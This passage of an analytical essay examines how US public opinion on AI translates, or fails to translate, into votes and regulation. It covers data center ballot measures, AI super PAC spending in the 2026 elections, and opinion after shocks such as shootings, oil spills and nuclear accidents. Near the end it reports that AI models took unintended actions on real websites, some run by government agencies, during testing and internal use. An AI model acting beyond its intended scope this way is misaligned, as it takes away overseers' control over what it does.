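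The ballot measures and Buchanan's poll are compatible because voting on a single issue differs from choosing a candidate. A ballot measure isolates one issue, so voters can reject a data center without giving up anything else they want from politics. They do not have to care much about it either, because once they have the ballot, marking one side takes no more effort than marking the other. In a candidate race, opinion on an issue affects the result only if it outweighs all other considerations for some voters.

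Suppose 70% of a town's 100,000 voters oppose a data center and 30% support it. The opponents would win a ballot measure by 40,000 votes. Now suppose two candidates for Congress take opposite sides on the project, 1% of voters choose between them on this issue alone, and everyone else splits evenly.

| Share who vote on this issue | Lead for the candidate who opposes the project |
|---|---|
| 1% | 400 votes (0.4 points) |
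| 10% | 4,000 votes (4 points) |
| 100%, as on a ballot measure | 40,000 votes (40 points) |

Opinion about the data center is identical in every row. A lead of 0.4 points would decide only a very close race, and it would disappear if both candidates opposed the project.

### Why data center votes are not votes on safety

The local results are good evidence that people will vote against part of the AI industry when they can do so directly, but much weaker evidence about safety regulation. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists voters' worries as water, electricity and land use, noise, and pressure on local grids. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) points to utility costs and pollution. Testing an AI model before release would not address any of these concerns.

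People who vote to keep a data center out of their town can still use AI that runs elsewhere, so they lose little except the jobs and tax revenue the site might have brought. A strict safety law could delay or limit the AI products they use, so the same voters might not support one. Someone who fears losing control of AI, on the other hand, might still welcome a data center that pays for a new school.

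Polls do not show how many people both oppose local data centers and want more AI regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 61% opposed new data centers in their area and 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. At least 29% must have held both opinions, but as many as 32% could have opposed new data centers without saying the government had done too little.

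Wider fears about AI probably played some part. Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers, though he also took the complaints about bills and water seriously. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless", and some apparently suspected that the buildings would be used for surveillance. These people had both strong feelings and practical objections, a combination that Conner and colleagues would expect to produce action. Few voters are likely to feel so strongly about a testing requirement.

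The contests were also far from a random sample of the country. Ohio had 21 of the 41, and four of those concerned rezoning in one city, Wilmington. Questions like these tend to reach the ballot where residents are already fighting over a project. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, so voters were only expressing a view. Still, many of the others were binding, and Persily saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

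### What the campaign groups bought

Most of the election money on AI came from two rival networks of super PACs, American campaign groups that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, while the other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. All AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

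By the summer, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, with two primaries still to come, and that Public First's candidates had won all but one of their races. The two networks have opposing aims, so their results cannot both show that voters shared their view of AI. More likely, both mostly backed candidates who would have won anyway.

Candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The overall win rate, which Fairshake's spokesman put at about 92%, therefore greatly overstates what the money achieved.

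The competitive races provide more evidence, though still not much. The next table combines figures from Stan, Fortune (2026) and the race-by-race account in White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. It gives a range where their totals differ.

| Contest | What the group did | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores | About $8 million | Bores lost |
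| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First and its allies backed Bores | $15–19 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates backed Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.1–4.8 million | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future backed Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary | $509,000 | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First opposed Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
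| Alabama 2nd District | Public First backed Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | $960,000 | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First backed Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | $263,000 | Ricketts won in November |

The table gives little support to Public First's claim that the election was a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation. Apart from Ricketts, the Republicans in these November races lost regardless of which network helped or opposed them. Stan notes that most Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races lost. Cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million on the Republican side of the Ohio Senate race, and the Republican lost there too. A national swing to the Democrats is enough to explain all of these results, even if AI had no effect.

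Ohio's result is also hard to interpret because the winner, Sherrod Brown, made data centers a central part of his campaign, as Trapnell reports, and called the Republican, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". An analyst could credit Brown's victory to data centers, to resentment of the cryptocurrency money or to the national swing, and the result alone would not show which explanation was right.

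The most expensive contest gave voters almost no choice on AI. Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, became the main target of the industry's money. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculates that the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, about two-fifths of their total spending on primaries. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Fortune reports that he then promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Bores's defeat therefore does not show that Democrats in the district had turned against regulation.

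### Opinion that politicians fear

Politicians may respond to an opinion before anyone votes on it. Political scientists use the term "latent opinion" for views that voters have not yet acted on but might if an opponent or a scandal gave them a reason. A legislator can decide today to avoid a vote that an opponent could use in an attack advertisement in two years. On this view, the 1% in Buchanan's poll matters less than voters' stated support for a crackdown.

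Two governors' behaviour during the campaign fits this account. Mills reports that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centers as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, took this as a sign of growing public resistance, but he had not seen either governor's private polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so their results do not show whether the change helped.

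The industry's groups also became more careful. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million when the campaign ended, so it had not run out of money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

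Latent opinion could help explain why so few people based their vote on AI. If candidates in both parties move towards the popular position, as Bores and Lasher did within one party, voters have no reason to choose between them on that issue. If very few voters cite AI in a post-election poll, that could then mean either that the public had no influence or that it had already got what it wanted. Researchers would have to look at what legislators do in office to tell which.

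On that test, the record on other issues is discouraging. Background checks for gun buyers failed in the Senate despite overwhelming public support. Legislators also consider how likely each side is to punish them, so a small group of single-issue voters can outweigh a large majority. White argues that cryptocurrency groups have power in Congress largely because legislators fear being punished by them, and that the groups' losses in November weakened that power. The AI industry's groups may now be weaker too, which would make it easier for legislators to support regulation but would not force them to.

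Legislators who fear voters are also more likely to pass laws on data centers than on safety. Annie Andrews, Graham's opponent in South Carolina, could make her attack with just a nickname, "Data Center Darline." A vote against pre-release testing is much harder to turn into a slogan while most people can't name anyone hurt by an untested model. Legislators can back a moratorium on data center construction or a cap on electricity bills and take credit for standing up to the AI companies, while still leaving those companies to test their own models.

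## What happened to public support after shocks in other fields

Support for stricter rules often jumps after a disaster and then loses much of the gain within a year or two. American opinion followed this pattern on gun laws after mass shootings and on offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In Japan, however, public opinion kept turning against nuclear power for at least a year after the 2011 Fukushima accident and took more than a decade to swing back. Laws passed in response to public alarm tend to remain in force after the alarm fades.

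### What an event adds to a mixed opinion

The woman described earlier has six considerations for regulation and four against, and she answers a pollster from whichever three come to mind, so she says yes 67% of the time. If an accident gives her two new reasons for regulation, perhaps that a simple test would have caught the fault and that the company had ignored a warning, she has eight considerations for and four against. Of the 220 possible sets of three, 56 have all three in favour and 112 have two in favour, so she now says yes 76% of the time.

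If she has forgotten both new reasons by the time the next pollster calls, she goes back to 67%.

The same two reasons have different effects on people who start elsewhere:

| Considerations for and against | Says yes before the event | Says yes with two more reasons for |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 18% | 36% |
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 64% |
| 6 and 4 | 67% | 76% |
| 8 and 2 | 93% | 95% |

Firm supporters hardly move, because they already supported regulation. People who lean against regulation have the most room to move, but in Zaller's account they are also the most likely to reject the new reasons, at least if they follow politics closely. An event should therefore most reliably move people like Elena, whose considerations for and against are fairly even.

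An event can also start an argument that adds reasons on both sides. If the woman with six reasons for regulation and four against gains two more of each, she says yes only 62% of the time. An accident could therefore slightly reduce support for regulation if opponents explained what it meant as quickly as supporters did.

### Whether ambivalent people overreact

Some psychologists have proposed that ambivalent people react more strongly than others to good or bad news, which they call response amplification. Irwin Katz and Glen Hass developed the idea from research on race and disability in the United States. Katz argued that many white Americans felt both sympathy and aversion towards Black people, and that any one-sided information about a Black person would discredit one of these feelings. To relieve the resulting discomfort, they would express the other feeling more strongly. They would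 then praise a Black person more than a white person for the same success, and condemn a Black person more harshly for the same failure.

*Vigilance or Tolerance?* (Tison, 2002), a doctoral dissertation that Hass supervised, describes the main experiment, which Hass, Katz and colleagues published in 1991. White students played a trivia game in teams. Each team's captain, who was secretly working for the researchers, chose the questions and read them out. Half the captains were Black and half were white. In some games the captain picked easy questions and read them clearly, so the team did well. In others the captain picked hard questions, wasted time and made irrelevant comments, so the team did badly. The students then rated their captain's ability, motivation and social qualities.

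After a failure, students rated the Black captain significantly lower than a white captain who had behaved in the same way. After a success, they generally rated the Black captain higher, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had only assumed that many of the students were ambivalent, so they ran the game again and measured ambivalence. More ambivalent students gave higher ratings after a success. They also tended to give lower ratings after a failure, but that link was weak and could have been due to chance. The first study therefore clearly supported only the theory's prediction about failure, and the second only its prediction about success.

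In 1997, David Bell and Victoria Esses proposed a simpler explanation. An ambivalent person has both favourable and unfavourable thoughts, and the situation brings one set to mind. They measured Canadian students' ambivalence towards Indigenous peoples, and a week later played them music intended to lift or lower their mood. The music did not have the predicted effect. Bell and Esses then regrouped the students by reported mood and compared the happiest third with the unhappiest third. In this comparison, ambivalent students' views of Indigenous people varied with mood more than their views of other Canadians did, while the remaining students showed no such difference. Regrouping after a disappointing first result makes a chance finding more likely. It also loses the benefit of random assignment, since students who were already cheerful may have differed in other ways.

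Tison writes that many researchers failed to reproduce response amplification. Her second experiment, run after the attacks of September 11, 2001, tested a possible mechanism for the effect. Participants read a text that stressed either tolerance of people of Middle Eastern origin or vigilance towards them, then sorted words from non-words as quickly as they could. She expected ambivalent participants to be faster than others at recognising words that matched the text, but they were not.

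The theory is a poor basis for predicting reactions to a technological disaster. The experiments concern judgments of people from stigmatised groups, where participants may worry about seeming prejudiced. Few people have similar worries when judging an oil rig. The effect also appeared mostly when participants were personally involved, and usually not when they only read a description of a stranger. Most people are similarly uninvolved in the disasters they hear about. The sampling model gives a better-supported reason to expect mixed opinions to move, and it does not require anyone to overreact.

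### How attention rises and falls

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in public attention to social problems. At first only experts and campaigners notice a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Their enthusiasm weakens as they learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines, often because another problem has begun to alarm the public. After that, the issue gets little attention most of the time, though more than it did before the cycle began. Any agencies or programs created during the period of enthusiasm may continue their work.

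Downs was writing about public attention, which can fade without changing opinion. A person can stop thinking about oil spills and still favour strict rules for tankers when a pollster asks, though support should fade with attention among people who see reasons both for and against the rules. Discovering the costs of the rules gives people new reasons to oppose them, so it should reduce support for longer than fading attention does.

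### What organised groups do with an event

Downs says little about who uses the public's attention while it lasts. The political scientist Thomas Birkland took up that question in *After Disaster* by comparing the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He studied focusing events, which are sudden and fairly rare, cause harm or show that it is possible, and affect an identifiable place or group of people. The public and policymakers learn of these events at almost the same time, so officials cannot prepare a response before voters hear the news.

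Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance which will matter. Much depends on whether an organised group is ready to explain the event and propose a remedy. In the United States, a community of scientists and engineers pressed Congress to reduce the damage from future earthquakes. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and debate after them dealt mostly with relief for the victims.

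*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues, 2021) points out that most disasters increase attention without changing policy. Opportunities for new law usually come after several events, sometimes in neighbouring places, have revealed the same problem, and seldom after just one. They also pass quickly, usually once the press and public lose interest in the disaster and the recovery.

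Attention can even make agreement harder. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which often dominate political debate in the United States but rarely change policy. On such a divisive subject, each side fills the debate with its own account of the cause and the solution, partly to crowd out its rivals. Voters with mixed views hear new arguments on both sides, as in the case where support fell from 67% to 62%.

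Harm that builds up slowly follows a different course from a sudden shock. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even the COVID-19 pandemic was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because experts had expected a pandemic and it spread over weeks and months. It still took up much of Congress's time, but by early 2021 it had not led to lessons that would help with similar dangers in future.

### How a new law can reduce the demand for more

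Support for "more regulation" can also fall because the public has got some. In Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compares the public to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when the room is warm enough. He expresses the idea in an equation:

relative preference = preferred level − current policy

People's preferred level of a policy is how much of it they want in total, and their relative preference is how much more or less they want than they have. Most polls on regulation measure the relative preference. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether government had done too little to regulate AI, respondents had to compare the rules they wanted with those they thought existed.

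In a hypothetical example, strictness is scored from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a complete ban), the public wants rules at 60, and the law stands at 30.

| Moment | Preferred level | Current law | Relative preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an accident | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Just after the accident | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| After a new law | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| A year later | 65 | 60 | 5 |

By the last row, the relative preference for more regulation has dropped from 45 to 5. A pollster who asked only about "more regulation" might report that the public had lost interest, although people want stricter rules than they did before the accident. The relative preference a year later would have been 35 if the legislature had passed nothing, and −15 if it had set the law at 80, in which case most people would have wanted looser rules.

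Wlezien tested the idea with American opinion on government spending. Every year from 1973 to 1991, pollsters asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defence, cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. He subtracted the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little", and compared changes in the difference with changes in the money Congress had approved. Demand for more spending fell when Congress approved more for defence or for the social programs as a group, and rose when it approved less.

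On the same measure, demand for more AI regulation was 57 and then 60 in Annenberg's two 2026 surveys, so it would have to fall a long way before the public was satisfied.

The amount of defence Americans wanted also changed. Nobody had asked them how much they wanted in total, so Wlezien used their dislike of the Soviet Union as a rough substitute. A disaster could have a similar effect, making people want stricter rules just as the law gets stricter. *Degrees of Democracy*, a later book on the theory, says that more policy lowers demand "other things being equal", but other things often change after a disaster.

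The theory also requires people to know roughly what the government has done. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), an interview with Wlezien and his colleague Stuart Soroka, newspapers and television give a good indication of which way national policy is moving, and the public as a whole adjusts, including people who are not especially well informed. But a rule about how companies test equipment is harder to follow than a budget change, which can be reported in a headline, and Wlezien expected little or no adjustment where people lack information. A weak safety law with an impressive name might also reduce demand for regulation as much as a strong one.

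### Gun laws after mass shootings

Gallup has asked Americans for decades whether laws on the sale of firearms should be stricter, less strict or kept as they are. Support for stricter laws rose suddenly and then fell more slowly, most clearly after three school shootings.

| Shooting | Wanted stricter laws before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy Hook, December 2012 | 43% (October 2011) | 58% (December 2012) | 47% (October 2014) |
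| Parkland, February 2018 | 60% (October 2017) | 67% (March 2018) | 64% (October 2019) |
| Uvalde, May 2022 | 52% (October 2021) | 66% (June 2022) | 56% (October 2023) |

After the Sandy Hook school shooting, support for stricter gun laws rose by 15 percentage points, but about three-quarters of that gain disappeared within two years. After Uvalde, support rose by 14 points, then fell by ten by the following autumn. The rise after Parkland was smaller and lasted better, but Gallup took its 2017 poll days after a massacre in Las Vegas, so the starting figure was already high. The 2019 poll followed mass shootings in El Paso and Dayton, which may have revived fading support.

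These polls help distinguish Downs's account from Wlezien's. A month after Uvalde, Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which added checks on buyers under 21 and funded state programs to take guns from dangerous people. Support for stricter laws had fallen nine points by October, as Wlezien would predict. But it also fell nine points in the ten months after Sandy Hook, even though a bill to extend background checks had failed in the Senate. A few states had tightened their laws, but for most Americans the rules had not changed. Fading attention is the simpler explanation for that fall, and it may also account for most of the fall after Uvalde.

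Support for stricter gun laws did not quite return to its old level after each shooting. After the three peaks, it fell to lows of 47% in 2014, 52% in 2021 and 56% in 2023. Repeated shootings may have given more people a permanent reason to want stricter laws. This explanation is uncertain, because much larger changes have happened without any single event to explain them. In 1990, 78% of Americans wanted stricter gun laws, and support then declined for two decades, despite the Columbine school shooting in 1999.

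In the weeks after the Sandy Hook shooting, Gallup found that about four in ten Americans still did not want stricter gun laws, so the rise in support was far from universal. Gallup's totals don't show whether people with mixed views changed their positions most.

The 2022 law was also much milder than what most of the public wanted. It passed the Senate with 65 votes, including those of 15 Republicans, because it left out wider background checks and a ban on semi-automatic rifles. Australia went much further after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996. Within two weeks, the conservative national government and state governments from both major parties had agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and to buy back those already in private hands. Party agreement was only part of the reason for the difference, since Australians also had no constitutional right to own guns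 and no lobby as strong as the National Rifle Association.

### Two oil spills

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. In a Pew poll that February, 63% of Americans had said the government should allow more offshore drilling. Support fell to 44% in June, while oil was still flowing, but recovered to 57% by March 2011. In March 2012 it was 65%, slightly higher than before the spill.

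The recovery fits Downs's stage in which people notice costs. Gasoline became much more expensive between the summer of 2010 and the spring of 2012, and more drilling seemed likely to make fuel cheaper. The spill had given people a strong reason to oppose drilling, but it stopped in July 2010, and drivers continued to see the price of gasoline every week.

The executive branch acted mostly without Congress. It suspended deepwater drilling for several months, broke up the agency that had both collected money from drilling and policed its safety, and later issued stricter equipment rules. The House of Representatives passed a drilling safety bill in July 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress did not pass a law about the spill until 2012, and that law was mainly meant to send most of the resulting fines to the Gulf states.

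An earlier, much smaller spill led to a stronger law. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil, about a twentieth of what later escaped in the Gulf. DeLeo and colleagues credit the accident with ending a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of disasters and scandals from a group that studies the future of AI, notes that the law phased in double hulls for tankers.

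Congress had argued over oil spill bills for years before the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, so legislators had drafts to work from. The public also had one company and one captain to blame, and double hulls for tankers were an obvious remedy. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, three companies blamed one another for a failure a mile under the sea. Both parties had voted almost unanimously for the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, but drilling had become a partisan issue by 2008, when Republicans campaigned on the slogan "Drill, baby, drill".

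The law's timetable for double hulls ran until 2015. Few voters were likely to be thinking about the Exxon Valdez spill by then, but shipowners still had to replace their single-hull tankers. A year of strong public feeling had been enough because the law would stay in force even if that feeling faded.

### Nuclear power after three accidents

CBS News and its polling partners asked Americans several times whether they would approve of building more nuclear power plants:

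| Date | Approved |
|---|---|
| 1977, before Three Mile Island | 69% |
| April 1979, after Three Mile Island | 46% |
| 1986, after Chernobyl | 34% |
| 2008 | 57% |
| March 2011, after Fukushima | 43% |

AI Impacts judged the harm from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania too small to measure. Yet approval of nuclear power after the accident was 23 points lower than two years earlier, and it did not recover. In a 1994 review of three decades of American polls, Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap found that opponents of new plants outnumbered supporters by the early 1980s, several years before the Chernobyl disaster.

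The accident was probably not the only cause. Electricity companies had already cancelled many planned reactors because of rising costs, and an anti-nuclear movement had grown through the 1970s. AI Impacts concludes that Three Mile Island reinforced safety regulation that was already getting stricter. No company started building a new nuclear plant in the United States for decades afterwards. The accident gave an organised movement evidence for its existing claims, and Birkland would expect an event to matter most in that situation.

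American opinion recovered much faster after Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to a Japanese plant's cooling systems. Gallup found that 57% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy in early March 2011, just before the accident, and again a year later. The drop that CBS News found in the weeks after the accident seems to have been temporary, although the two pollsters asked different questions. The disaster was far from the United States, and American reactors kept working.

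In Japan, where more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, opposition to nuclear power instead grew over time. In a 2009 government survey, about 60% of Japanese people wanted to expand nuclear power. Pew found in the spring of 2011, shortly after the accident, that 44% wanted to reduce the country's use of it. A year later, 70% did.

The thermostatic model does not explain this rise, because Japan had shut down nearly all its reactors by the spring of 2012, which should have reduced demand for further cuts. Either the level of nuclear power people wanted had fallen even faster than the actual level, or they took the question to be about long-term plans and did not trust the government to keep the reactors closed. Evacuees also still could not go home, and investigators kept finding failures by the plant's owner and its regulator, so the news kept giving people reasons to oppose nuclear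 power long after the explosions.

Japan created a new nuclear regulator in 2012, after the Fukushima accident, and allowed the first reactors to restart under stricter rules in 2015. Public opinion took longer to shift. In February 2023, 51% of respondents to a poll by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun favoured restarting reactors, the first majority in its polls since the accident. Energy prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine. As with drilling, a new cost seems to have changed people's minds more than the passage of time did.

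Italy and Germany went further than Japan. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and the country closed all its plants. A later government planned to build new ones, but 94% of those who voted in a second referendum, three months after Fukushima, rejected the plan. Germany decided in 2011 to close all its reactors. When the last of them shut in April 2023, 59% of Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD said the decision was wrong. That could be a thermostatic response to a policy that had gone as far as it could, or a reaction to the same energy crisis that changed opinion in Japan, but we can't tell which from one poll.

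### Why some shifts last

Repeated shocks are the most common feature of the cases where the change in public opinion lasted. American opposition to nuclear power grew through two accidents in seven years, and each wave of school shootings seems to have left support for gun laws a little higher. A second event reminds people of reasons they were starting to forget and makes the first harder to dismiss as bad luck. Laws can follow the same pattern. In 1964 the American public learned that doctors had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. According to AI Impacts, this led to some hearings, lawsuits and hospital review committees. Two more scandals followed in 1971 and 1972, over the deliberate infection of children with hepatitis and the withholding of treatment from Black men with syphilis. In 1974 Congress passed a law on research with human subjects.

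Clear blame also seems to help, since people who know who was at fault have a reason to support a particular rule. But people can also blame the wrong thing. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events that turned Europeans against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, although the disease came from cattle feed and had nothing to do with the crops. Opposition to the crops rose by more than ten points in many countries between 1996 and 1999, and the European Union stopped approving new ones. AI Impacts attributes the same result to the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, so it is impossible to tell how much either event contributed.

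After a shock, having a policy ready affects whether a law passes more than it affects public opinion. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Others had warned for a decade that certain chemicals in aerosols and refrigerators could destroy the layer, so governments knew which ones to restrict, and they agreed to do so in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, voters who wanted action had no equally simple measure to demand, and most had changed their minds before Congress settled on one.

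Agreement between parties probably protects both a law and public support for it. If leaders on both sides accept the same lesson from a disaster, their supporters hear few reasons to reject it. Where the parties were already divided, as over guns, Congress passed a small law or none, even when most of the public wanted more. But the causation can also run the other way, because politicians agree more easily when the public is united and no powerful industry objects.

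The dated polls here cover only three shootings, one oil spill and three nuclear accidents, and the nuclear accidents had different effects in different countries. Seven events are too few to test four possible explanations, particularly when the explanations tend to occur together. The Oil Pollution Act had clear blame, a ready policy and party agreement, so nobody can say which of these were necessary for it to pass. The longer list from AI Impacts adds events but no polls, and it favours events that campaigners managed to use. It is much less likely to include disasters that frightened people for a month and changed nothing, so it makes shocks look more powerful than they usually are.

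## How AI events have moved opinion, and what future ones might do

People in Switzerland and the United States became warier of AI after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the clearest shift in opinion to follow an AI event. American opinion began to worsen again around the spring of 2025, well before the AI events of late 2026. None of the polls below isolates the effect of the 2026 events, so predictions about future events have to rest mainly on experiments and on what happened in other fields.

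### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022 and another 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both times they asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision, ranging from spotting fake news and pricing insurance to diagnosing patients, choosing job candidates and releasing prisoners. The table averages the answers across all seven.

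| An AI decision would be | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Rather unacceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Don't know | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The share of people choosing the strongest rejection grew by about six points, and the share choosing either "unacceptable" answer grew by about five. The neutral group stayed almost the same size, so there is no sign that ChatGPT mainly moved people out of it. But these were separate samples, so they can't show whether some people left the neutral group while others joined it.

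The share who wanted only humans to make such decisions rose from 18% to 26%. Wanting only humans to decide is closer to a view about rules than the answers on acceptability are. But two-thirds of people in 2023 wanted humans and AI to share the work in some way.

Baumann and colleagues report only an association, and their study cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the change. Everyone in Switzerland got access to ChatGPT at about the same time, so there was no comparison group, and by 2023 only 54 people in the sample had never heard of it. Other things could also have contributed over the seventeen months. For example, news coverage of AI grew sharply, though ChatGPT was a large part of the reason.

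ChatGPT is still a likely cause, for two reasons. Concern about AI rose by 14 points in Pew's American surveys between 2022 and 2023, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to Switzerland. And both Swiss questionnaires described AI with the same examples, such as voice assistants and self-driving cars, so respondents were not simply taking "AI" to mean a new product. If ChatGPT was responsible, it made people warier of AI in jobs that have little to do with chatbots.

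Over the same 17 months, university-educated people's acceptance of AI stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell clearly for five of the seven decisions, but men's fell clearly only for loans.

### Eleven Americans a day

Surveys 17 months apart are too infrequent to separate the effects of individual events. For *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) has surveyed about 11 new people every day since April 18, 2024. They rate how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a scale from −3 to +3. By May 31, 2026, 8,551 Americans had answered.

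Americans' average support for AI development fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30, though they still leaned in favor of it. Jones estimates that support rose by 0.41 points a year until about April 18, 2025, then fell by 0.98 points a year.

Jones did not test whether any particular news event caused the turn. The date of the turn is uncertain by about five weeks either way, so many events could fit. A single shock should produce a sudden drop, but in Jones's fitted model, support changes direction and then declines for more than a year. This looks more like people gradually accumulating reasons. When people explained their answers, the odds that they mentioned water or electricity multiplied by about 6.5 each year.

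The closest thing to an event in these data is the November 2024 election, in which Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. In December 2024, Republicans' support for AI development overtook Democrats'. Jones hypothesizes that people may back a powerful technology more when their own party controls the government.

Daily sampling is, in principle, a good way to measure the effect of an event. Jones picks each day's group at random from the same online pool, so people questioned just before an event should resemble those questioned just after it. The problem is that the samples are small. Jones's published figures imply that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. We can use that to calculate how large a change would have to be to stand out from chance, and compare it with the fall that the trend since April 2025 would produce without any event.

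| Days compared on each side of the event | People on each side | Smallest change that stands out | Fall from the trend alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1.4 points | under 0.01 |
| 7 | 77 | 0.5 points | 0.02 |
| 30 | 330 | 0.25 points | 0.08 |
| 90 | 990 | 0.14 points | 0.24 |

A comparison of single weeks would detect an event's effect only if the event lowered support by about as much as support fell over the whole two years. Comparing the three months before an event with the three months after would detect smaller changes, but the existing decline would then look like the effect of an event even if none had occurred.

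An analyst therefore has to ask whether support for developing AI fell faster than expected. Jones extended the trend to predict an average of 0.01 for December 2026, which is a baseline for judging the effect of the autumn's events. If the actual average is far lower, the events may have damaged AI's standing. The average would still not directly measure support for regulation, because the question is about developing AI.

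### The events of 2026

Other polls also show that Americans' opinion of AI was worsening before the autumn of 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. A slight majority also told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

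In September, leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI called for a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump resisted the idea because he feared China would gain an advantage. Voters therefore heard arguments for and against a slowdown at nearly the same time.

Many Americans wanted a slower pace long before AI companies' leaders asked for one. In May 2025, 77% said companies should develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). In an Economist/YouGov poll published in May 2026, 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, taken after the leaders' call, 64% thought so.

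The gap between the last two figures is much more likely to reflect a difference between the pollsters than reassurance from the call. Two other polls from September show how large such differences can be. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 19% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 52% disapproved. In the AP-NORC poll less than two weeks later, 31% approved and 67% disapproved. An event is unlikely to have raised both approval and disapproval by more than ten points. The first poll recorded 29% as unsure, while the second recorded almost no one as unsure.

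A fair comparison needs the same pollster and question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18 to 21, describes growing concern. But concern had been growing for more than a year, so a further rise would not show that the call caused it. The share who ranked AI among their top five issues also rose between August and October, during an election campaign.

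The September polls suggest that Democratic and Republican voters may interpret the next event differently. In *Trump and AI*, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but YouGov found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI "very serious", compared with 29% of Republicans.

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, though the company called the impact minimal. Three weeks earlier, CBS News had reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Because the disclosure matched what these people already expected, it could have made them surer of their view without changing their answer to a poll.

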